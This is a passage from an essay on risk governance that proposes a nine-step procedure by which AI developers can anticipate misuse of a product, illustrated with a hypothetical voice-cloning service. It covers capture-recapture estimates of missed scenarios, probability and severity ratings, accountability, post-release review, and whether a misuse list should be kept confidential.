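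The tiers may also be hard to apply consistently. One of Zhang's own profiles puts a researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products in the tier for people who run their own models. The attributes are more useful for finding gaps, since an empty row shows what a team has failed to consider. Zhang also recommends completing the profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This prevents a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that it was only worried about amateurs.

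### A procedure in nine steps

The procedure below combines the more promising parts of the methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Insiders write private lists | Indirect evidence from research on brainstorming |
| 2. Outsiders who know real abuse write separate lists | Indirect evidence that separate teams find different threats; the choice of outsiders is a judgement |
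| 3. Both groups add scenarios, using prompts about actors, aims and means | Some evidence that prompts lengthen lists, but little about misuse in particular |
| 4. Both groups look through records of past incidents | Some evidence that people find relevant harms they had missed |
| 5. Someone merges the lists | Judgement alone |
| 6. Other people independently estimate probability and severity | Fairly good evidence for averaging probabilities; little for severity |
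| 7. Someone writes the case against release | Mixed evidence |
| 8. A named person answers every serious scenario | Judgement, informed by case histories |
| 9. Staff compare the list with observed misuse | Judgement alone |

### Collecting the scenarios

Suppose a company is about to launch a voice-cloning service. Eight employees, including an engineer, a salesperson and someone from customer support, spend half an hour writing answers to the question "How could someone use this to do harm?" They work alone because groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer distinct ideas, and because a junior employee may be reluctant to say in a meeting that the main feature could help a stalker.

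The company dates the lists and keeps them for a later check against observed misuse.

Meanwhile, four outsiders write their own lists from a plain description of the service. They are a bank's fraud investigator, a helpline worker who supports victims of domestic abuse, an adviser who teaches older people about scams, and a former election official. They don't see the employees' lists, because those might steer them towards the same ideas. In the hospital study, two similar teams each missed most of the risks the other found, so a second list should help. But nobody seems to have compared insiders with outsiders like these on an AI product.

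Each scenario takes only a sentence or two and doesn't need to explain how to carry out the misuse. A contributor might write, "A former partner copies someone's voice and sends messages to their friends to isolate that person."

The company then hands out prompts that cover different actors (a stranger, a relative, a criminal group, a customer who starts out with a legitimate purpose) and different aims (money, revenge, control, political influence). It also asks people to start with a victim and work backwards. Both groups then look through past incidents involving similar products. A language model could suggest more scenarios at this stage. Prompts and examples come last so that they don't narrow the first lists, although no experiment has tested whether the order matters for misuse scenarios.

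Merging the lists takes judgement. One workable rule is to combine two scenarios if the same safeguard would deal with both. Under this rule, a caller imitating a grandson and one imitating a daughter would count as one scenario, but a caller imitating a company director would be separate, because the company could require a second person to approve payments. Whoever merges the lists should record where each scenario came from and keep even the unlikely ones for the next stage.

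### How many scenarios are missing?

Before seeing the prompts, the employees listed 24 scenarios and the outsiders listed 18. Twelve were on both lists, so the two groups had 30 distinct scenarios between them.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both groups missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

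The outsiders found 12 of the employees' 24 scenarios, or half. If they also found half of all the scenarios there are to find, their 18 are half of the total, so the total is 36. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the number of shared items, which gives 24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36. The two lists together contain 30 different scenarios, so about six are missing.

The formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning a scenario on the employees' list is no more likely than any other to be on the outsiders' list. That is rarely true, because some misuses are far more obvious than others. Suppose there are really 60 scenarios, 20 obvious and 40 obscure.

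| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that exist | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Employees find | 16 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 24 |
| Outsiders find | 14 (70%) | 4 (10%) | 18 |
| Both find, on average | 11.2 | 0.8 | 12 |

The two lists are the same size as before and overlap just as much, so the formula still gives 36, but 30 scenarios are missing instead of six. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because both groups find the same obvious scenarios, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. A misuse that neither group could have imagined doesn't affect the calculation.

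The estimate can also be too high if the employees think mostly of technical tricks and the outsiders mostly of scams, because their lists will overlap less than independent ones would. The estimate also depends on the merging rule. A stricter rule that produced only nine shared scenarios would give an estimated total of 48, with 15 missing. A looser rule that produced 15 shared scenarios would give a total of about 29, with only two missing.

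Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have separately inspected the same design or program. This helps them decide whether to inspect it again. With only a few inspectors, the estimates can be far too low. The method is also less suited to misuse scenarios than to software. Software inspectors examine a finished document and can usually agree on whether something is a fault, but there is no fixed limit to what a list of misuse scenarios could include, and some of the scenarios listed will never happen.

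A high estimate is therefore a good reason to hold another session, but the company shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low. It can also check the estimate against the scenarios that its later steps add. If the prompts and incident records add nine, for example, the list grows to 39, which already exceeds the estimated total of 36.

### Estimating probability and severity

Five people who didn't write the scenarios, including two with good forecasting records, now assess them. They read short summaries of similar length, to limit the influence of vivid stories. For each scenario, they answer "Of 100 services like this one, how many would have this happen in the first year?"

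Participants write down their answers before discussing them. Suppose their figures for a faked recording of an election candidate are 2, 5, 5, 10 and 28, which average 10. Before using that average, the company should ask the person who said 28 to explain. That person may know about a similar case or have just read about one.

Severity is harder to estimate. The experts who rated harms in the Farsight experiment barely agreed with one another, and much of the harm from a copied voice can't be measured in money. The figures below are invented.

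| Scenario | Chance in the first year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers imitate relatives to ask for money | 90% | $2 million across many victims | $1.8 million |
| A fraudster imitates a director to order a payment | 40% | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| A former partner uses a copied voice to control someone | 70% | Few victims, lasting fear | No sensible figure |
| Someone fakes a candidate's voice just before a vote | 10% | Possible effect on the result | No sensible figure |

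The company can rank the first two scenarios by expected loss, but not the others. It might therefore call a scenario serious if its expected loss exceeds a set amount, or if its harm would be grave or irreversible, however unlikely that harm is. This rule is a judgement, so the company should settle it before seeing the estimates.

The remaining scenarios can go on a watchlist that staff review regularly, so the developer keeps considering them without having to build a safeguard against each one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes something similar, a set of "research categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking.

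### Making someone answer

Suppose the managers of the voice-cloning service want to release it because a new consent check requires the speaker to record a sentence agreeing to the copy. They write down why they think the check is enough. Companies that follow the EU code already have to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail.

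Someone who sincerely doubts the decision then writes the case against it. The helpline worker might argue that the check stops strangers who copy recordings from the internet, but not an abusive partner who can pressure someone into agreeing. The managers have to respond to the argument itself. The experiments support using a real dissenter rather than an assigned one, but nobody has tested whether a written case leads to safer releases.

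Next, a named person answers every serious scenario in writing. The answer can be a safeguard, a delay, or a decision to accept the risk, with reasons. A promise to monitor the risk counts as an answer only if it includes who will watch for what, and what they will do if they see it. For the scenario about an abusive partner, the company might let anyone whose voice it has copied withdraw consent privately and have the copy deleted.

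No experiment supports this step, but the red cell cases suggest that warnings often fail because nobody has to respond. Safety frameworks are also weak at assigning responsibility. Of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored, ten described fairly well how the company decides whether to release a model, but only Microsoft's clearly designated people responsible for particular risks. Seven scored 10% or less on that point.

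It is less clear who the named person should be. A head of product has the authority to change the service but also wants to launch it. One way to meet the EU code is to make an executive who runs the business responsible for managing the risks, and to have a second executive, with no role in research or products, monitor how well the first does it. If a small company has nobody to spare for the second role, a board member could take it.

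### Checking the list against observed misuse

A year later, someone who didn't write the list compares it with what happened. Suppose the company has found 14 distinct kinds of misuse, and 11 of them match a scenario on its list of 39. Coverage is 79% (11 of 14) and precision is 28% (11 of 39). The count of misuse should include attempts that the safeguards blocked, so that successful prevention doesn't lower the score.

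The original lists show which steps were worth the effort. Suppose the employees' private lists contained seven of the 14 misuses and the outsiders' lists contained eight, with five on both. The outsiders then added three that the employees had missed, and the prompts or incident records supplied the eleventh match. One product is not enough for firm conclusions, but after five or six, a company would have better evidence about its own methods than almost any published research provides.

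Anthropic has set itself a similar comparison for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding them than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. A developer collecting misuse scenarios could compare insiders with outsiders in the same way.

The three misuses missing from the merged list deserve the most attention. If an employee's private list included one of them, the company lost it when merging the lists. If no one listed it, the company should ask who might have thought of it and invite someone like that next time.

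Stelling and colleagues found that nine of 12 companies had little or no documented process for identifying new kinds of risk after release. One version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said that monitoring should draw on misuse incidents and attempts, but the next version mentioned only "post-market monitoring". The company may not have changed what it does, but outsiders have less detail to check its practices against.

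### Would a limited release teach more?

Some developers would reply that they learn more from real users than from any exercise in imagination. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because of concerns about malicious uses. It now favours "iterative deployment", releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges that "we don't even have all the questions" and argues that this approach reveals threats from actual use and gives society time to adapt.

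OpenAI staff found misuses of GPT-3 that they hadn't anticipated, which supports this argument. Releasing a model also shows developers how common each misuse is, which people are bad at estimating.

However, a limited release may not include anyone who wants to cause harm. Suppose one in 2,000 customers of the voice-cloning service would use it for fraud. A trial with 1,000 customers would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a lower chance if the company chose customers it trusted. A trial without misuse therefore doesn't show that the service is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, made a similar point to Canada's House of Commons in 2026, saying that today's tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

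The misuse a company learns about through a trial also harms people. That harm may be tolerable if the misuse is spam and the company can stop it within a day, but not if the misuse could kill thousands of people. Staff are more likely to detect the kinds of misuse they are looking for, so a list of scenarios makes a trial more informative.

The argument for learning from release is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Zhang explains that the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access. If the voice-cloning company published its weights, it couldn't enforce the consent check or see most of the misuse that followed, so it would learn much less even from the comparison a year later. OpenAI accepts that a developer who shares weights should first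 consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

A company could therefore offer the service through its own website first, use what it learns to revise the list, and decide later whether to publish the weights. The order matters because the company can't withdraw the weights once it has published them.

### Could the list help the wrong people?

A ranked list of ways to misuse a product that also notes weak safeguards would help an attacker. Anthropic removed some details from the public version of its safety plans, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees.

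A scenario written in general terms carries less risk. Most criminals already know that they could imitate someone's relative, and they wouldn't learn how to do it from the scenario. But they may not know which check the company thinks they could get past, so the company can keep that information in a separate document that fewer people can read. Outside contributors need only the description of the service and their own lists.

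For biological weapons and other catastrophic misuse, even the general idea may be dangerous, so specialists should handle those scenarios under stricter rules. However, secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice what is missing. For everyday fraud and harassment, that drawback probably outweighs the risk of giving someone an idea.

Executives may also worry that someone suing the company could obtain the list. If the company had listed a scam and launched without addressing it, the document would look bad in court. This gives a company a reason not to write scenarios down, but it also makes the written answers more important. A record that staff considered a scenario and had a sensible reason for their response is easier to defend than a list of ignored warnings.

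### When the exercise becomes a formality

A company could follow all nine steps without changing anything. Employees could copy last year's scenarios, the outsiders could be friends of the founder, and the named person could quickly accept every risk without considering it properly. The data scientists who completed their responsible AI templates only after finishing the work did something similar.

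Commitments can also weaken over time. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 framework promised external testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that the company "may" share material with outside testers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic plans to have outside experts review the reports, which should help if the reviewers can also see the original lists and estimates.

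A company can test whether it uses the scenarios it collects by recording, after each release, which ones led to a new safeguard, a delay or a different design. If none did across three releases, either the products were unusually safe or nobody was using the list. Managers could add trivial safeguards to improve the record, but it is still harder to fake than a completed template, particularly if outside contributors can see how the company responded to their scenarios and say publicly if they were ignored.

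Keeping the exercise small may also help. A company with ten employees won't spend weeks on nine steps, and if it has to, it will probably treat them as a formality. It could start with private lists from three employees, an hour each with two people who deal with abuse, and one person who has to reply to the worst scenarios before launch. It could add the averaging, the incident search and the written case against release for a product that seemed more dangerous.
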